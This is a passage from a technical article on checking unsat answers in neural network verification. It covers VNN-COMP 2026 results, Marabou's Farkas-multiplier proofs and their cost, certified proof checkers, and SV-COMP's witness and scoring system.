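Vibecheck's clean record is strong evidence that its 1,161 accepted counterexamples are correct, since the organisers ran the network on every one. It also rules out the formatting mistakes that badly hurt other newcomers.

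The absence of penalties is much weaker evidence that Vibecheck's 1,947 unsat answers were correct. Vibecheck had found a violation itself on nearly all instances with a known violation, so it had no reason to claim a proof there. α,β-CROWN had 1,182 accepted counterexamples in the regular track, 21 more than Vibecheck. Leaving aside counterexamples that passed only within tolerance, Vibecheck therefore could have given a false unsat on at least 21 violated properties and didn't. If the number was close to 21, a tool that answered unsat in one of every ten such cases would still have had an 11% chance of avoiding a penalty.

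Agreement with α,β-CROWN provides better support for Vibecheck's proofs. Both tools solved every instance of ACAS Xu, safeNLP, Collins RUL CNN and cersyve, and they agree on all 608 properties that hold there, which make up 31% of Vibecheck's proofs. They also agree on many properties in other benchmarks, but the totals don't show exactly how many.

A tool with no penalties writes valid files and has no bug that often produces detectable errors, but its proofs may still be incorrect, as α,β-CROWN's clean record in 2024 illustrates.

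This gap matters more when an AI writes the verifier. If an AI assistant can write a complete verifier in two months, reading the code closely may take longer than writing it, and the code can change again the next day. A program that checks the verifier's proofs can stay short and unchanged, however the verifier was written.

### How Marabou proves an unsat answer

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz extended Marabou to produce proofs. Marabou splits the problem into cases, depending on whether a ReLU is active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it outputs zero). Once these states are fixed, the network is a set of linear equations, and Marabou has to show that no values satisfy both the equations and the limits on inputs and outputs.

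The proof is a tree of cases, and each final case, or leaf, has a list of multipliers. When the checker multiplies the equations by these numbers and adds the results, it gets a new equation that contradicts the limits.

In the small network with the violation y ≥ 2.5, let g be the output of the first neuron and f the output of the second. Suppose the verifier splits on the second neuron. If that neuron is active, f equals −x. Since f can't be negative, x is at most 0, and the first neuron therefore outputs g = 0. The network's equations in this case are

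f + x = 0 and y − g − 2f = 0.

Multiplying them by 2 and 1 and adding them gives the first line below. The limits y ≥ 2.5 and x ≥ −1, together with g = 0, give the second:

y + 2x − g = 0

y + 2x − g ≥ 2.5 − 2 − 0 = 0.5

The expression can't be both 0 and at least 0.5, so this case contains no violation. The numbers 2 and 1 are the whole proof for this leaf. If the second neuron is inactive, f is 0, x is at least 0 and g equals x. Adding the equations g − x = 0 and y − g − 2f = 0 gives y − x − 2f = 0, but the limits require y − x − 2f to be at least 2.5 − 1 − 0 = 1.5.

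A faulty verifier can't produce a valid proof of a false statement. For the violation y ≥ 1.5, the second line in the first case would end in 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which doesn't exclude 0. No other multipliers would work either, because x = −1 and y = 2 satisfy every constraint.

Finding the multipliers can take a long search, but checking them needs only multiplication and addition. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The multipliers don't have to be exact. For example, using 2 and 0.9 in the first case gives the sum 2x + 0.2f + 0.9y − 0.9g, which is still at least 0.25.

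The step from x ≤ 0 to g = 0 relies on the ReLU and doesn't follow from the linear equations. Marabou stores such steps as lemmas. Each lemma records the old bound, the multipliers that justify it, the new bound and the rule that derives the new bound from the old one. The checker accepts only rules on a fixed list.

A verifier may derive thousands of bounds, many of which never contribute to the final contradiction. Saving a separate proof for each would waste memory, so Marabou keeps only two lists of multipliers per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its upper bound, and updates them as it goes. Isac and colleagues later looked for ways to make the finished proofs smaller.

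### What proofs cost

Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz tested the method on 45 ACAS Xu networks and four properties. Marabou answered unsat for 113 of the 180 combinations, and its proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, or about one in 19,000. Of the 113 proofs, 97 passed. Most of the other 16 had a few bad leaves, but one had many.

The 77 failures were errors in the proofs, not in the answers. The researchers passed each rejected leaf to cvc5, a general logic solver with more reliable arithmetic, which took under 20 seconds to confirm that the leaf contained no violation. They suggest using a fast verifier for most cases and a slow, precise solver for the few where rounding has made the proof invalid.

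Producing the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the original problem. But the researchers switched off the parts of Marabou that couldn't yet produce proofs, and the 5.7% doesn't include any time lost by switching them off.

Proof size is a bigger obstacle than time. The 113 proofs averaged about 12,900 leaves, and each leaf may need one multiplier per equation. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons and five outputs, which give at least 305 equations. At eight bytes per number, the leaves of an average proof could take up about 30 megabytes, not counting lemmas.

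The two lists per variable grow faster still, because a larger network has both more variables and longer lists. With 100,000 neurons there would be about 200,000 variables and lists of up to 100,000 numbers. Storing them in full would take about 320 gigabytes, while the machine most teams chose in 2026 had 128. A program could leave out the many multipliers that would be zero, but a method that suits ACAS Xu may still not suit an image classifier.

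The number of leaves can also grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) notes that storing a whole proof can require a lot of memory even for small networks. Some large proofs may be unavoidable. If every true property had a short proof, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which is unproven and which most mathematicians expect to be false.

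Elboher and colleagues work on proofs for verifiers that use abstraction, which means replacing the network with a simpler one whose possible outputs include all those of the original. A complete proof must show both that the simpler network has no violation and that its outputs do include all of the original's. In the small network, for example, a verifier could replace each ReLU with the line z/2 + 1/2, which gives y ≤ 3/2 − x/2 ≤ 2. This rules out the violation y ≥ 2.5 without any split, but the proof must also show that the line never falls below the ReLU when z lies between −1 and 1.

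In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2026), Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer propose a different proof format that doesn't depend on one verifier. A proof records the tree of cases and which neurons the verifier fixed as active or inactive in each. The checker must then show that every case is impossible. The verifier has much less to write down, so more tools can produce such proofs. But the checker has to solve an optimisation problem at each leaf, which takes more computation than adding up equations and requires more complicated code.

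### What the user still has to trust

When a checker confirms a verifier's proof, users have to trust the checker instead of the verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. The checker avoids division, which makes its calculations more stable, but it can still round a sum to the wrong side of zero.

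*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a replacement proof checker called Imarabou. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the researchers could write the checker in it and also prove that the checker works. They proved a version of Farkas' lemma in Imandra and used it to justify the test at each leaf of the proof tree. The checker also follows the tree from the root to confirm that its structure is correct. Users have to trust Imandra, but not the programmers who wrote the checker.

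Neither checker can detect the error if the verifier has misread the problem. Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts recording the proof, and the 2022 method doesn't cover that stage. A parser that reads "or" as "and" could also lead to a valid proof of the wrong property. To rule this out, the checker would have to read the original network and property files with its own code. Even then, the proof would usually assume exact arithmetic, whereas the network rounds its calculations when it runs.

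Proofs are also available for only some networks. The 2022 method handles ReLU and other piecewise-linear functions, such as max-pooling, but not sigmoid or tanh. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), Marabou's proof mode still worked with only some of the tool's features. The 2022 method would not have covered Marabou's unsound answers on ViT, because those networks use softmax.

### How the software verification competition does it

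SV-COMP, the yearly competition for programs that verify ordinary software, already asks verifiers for evidence both when they report that a program meets its specification and when they report that it violates it. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) lists 61 verifiers for C and 16 validators, which are separate programs that check the verifiers' evidence. The competition had 36,402 verification tasks for C, about ten times the number of instances in VNN-COMP.

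The evidence is called a witness. If a verifier reports a bug, the witness describes how to reach it, much like a counterexample in VNN-COMP. If the verifier reports that a program is correct, the witness contains facts that make the proof easier to repeat. For a program that starts a counter at 0 and raises it by 1 until it reaches 10, a useful fact would be that the counter stays between 0 and 10. A validator has to confirm that this is true at the start, that each step preserves it and that it implies the property being verified. Such a witness is less than a full proof, because the validator still has to work out part of the proof itself.

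SV-COMP also scores the two kinds of error separately. A correct proof earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32, while a correct alarm earns 1 point and a false one loses 16. Both the reward and the penalty are twice as large for proofs, so the break-even risk is the same for proofs and alarms, at 1/17 (5.9%), almost the same as VNN-COMP's 1/16.

SV-COMP's organisers catch wrong proofs more often than VNN-COMP's do, because SV-COMP's tasks come with an expected answer. A tool therefore loses points for a false proof even if no rival finds the bug. The two competitions' penalties discourage guessing about equally in theory, but SV-COMP's work better in practice.

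SV-COMP introduces new requirements in stages. In 2026 it made the validation of correctness witnesses optional for multithreaded programs and for proofs that a program eventually stops, and this validation will be mandatory from 2027. The developers of verifiers and validators therefore have a year to adapt.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 verification tasks in SV-COMP's format, with networks and their components written as plain C code. A tool that verifies this code has to reason about the actual rounding, which avoids the mismatch between exact arithmetic and what the program computes. The largest of these networks has 170,000 parameters, far fewer than many in VNN-COMP.

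### Why VNN-COMP doesn't require unsat proofs yet

Ladner and colleagues call mandatory unsat proofs a "longer term goal" and link it to the growing research on proof generation. They don't say what the obstacles are, but the competition's results suggest several.

The organisers accepted 13,202 unsat answers in the regular track in 2026. If each came with a proof as large as the rough estimate for ACAS Xu, they would have to store and check about 400 gigabytes, and many of the competition's networks are far larger than those in ACAS Xu. The organisers already describe the cost of running the tools as high.

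The fastest tools also work differently from Marabou. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck use graphics processors to compute bounds for many regions at once. In principle, bound propagation can supply the same kind of evidence, because a checker could repeat the calculation using the lines the tool chose for each ReLU. But the tool would have to save those lines for every neuron in every region. It would also have to deal with rounding, because a bound that clears the threshold by only a few millionths in 32-bit arithmetic may fail a careful check even though the answer is right.

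The tools also use different methods. PyRAT, CORA and NNV describe sets of possible values with geometric shapes, NeuralSAT learns clauses, and several tools hand part of the problem to Gurobi. A common proof format would have to cover all of these methods, or the organisers would need a checker for each. SobolBox's unsat answers and NNV's probabilistic ones have no proof to submit, so a strict proof requirement would turn those answers into "unknown".

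VNN-COMP's scoring gives teams little reason to produce proofs. An unsat answer earns 10 points with or without one, and writing a proof can push an instance past its time limit. The tool *ny*, for example, can produce certificates for an external checker, but alabsystems switches them off in the mode intended for VNN-COMP so that the tool verifies as many properties as possible.

The organisers could follow SV-COMP and begin with optional proofs on a few benchmarks. ACAS Xu, safeNLP and SAT ReLU would be suitable because their networks are fully connected, use ReLU and have at most about 35,000 parameters. These benchmarks also account for 607 of α,β-CROWN's 1,982 accepted unsat answers. The results could list checked proofs in a separate column at first. Later, a checked proof could score more points than an unchecked one, to compensate teams for the extra running time.

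Starting with these three benchmarks would do little to strengthen the evidence where it is weakest. All three contain many known violations, so the competition already has a fair chance of catching false unsat answers there. Proofs would add far more on ViT, NN4Sys, YOLO and VGGNet16, which have no known violations. But these benchmarks include transformers, sigmoid functions and the competition's largest network, which are the hardest cases for current proof methods. Until those methods improve, planted counterexamples and known answers are a more practical way to test unsat answers on such networks.
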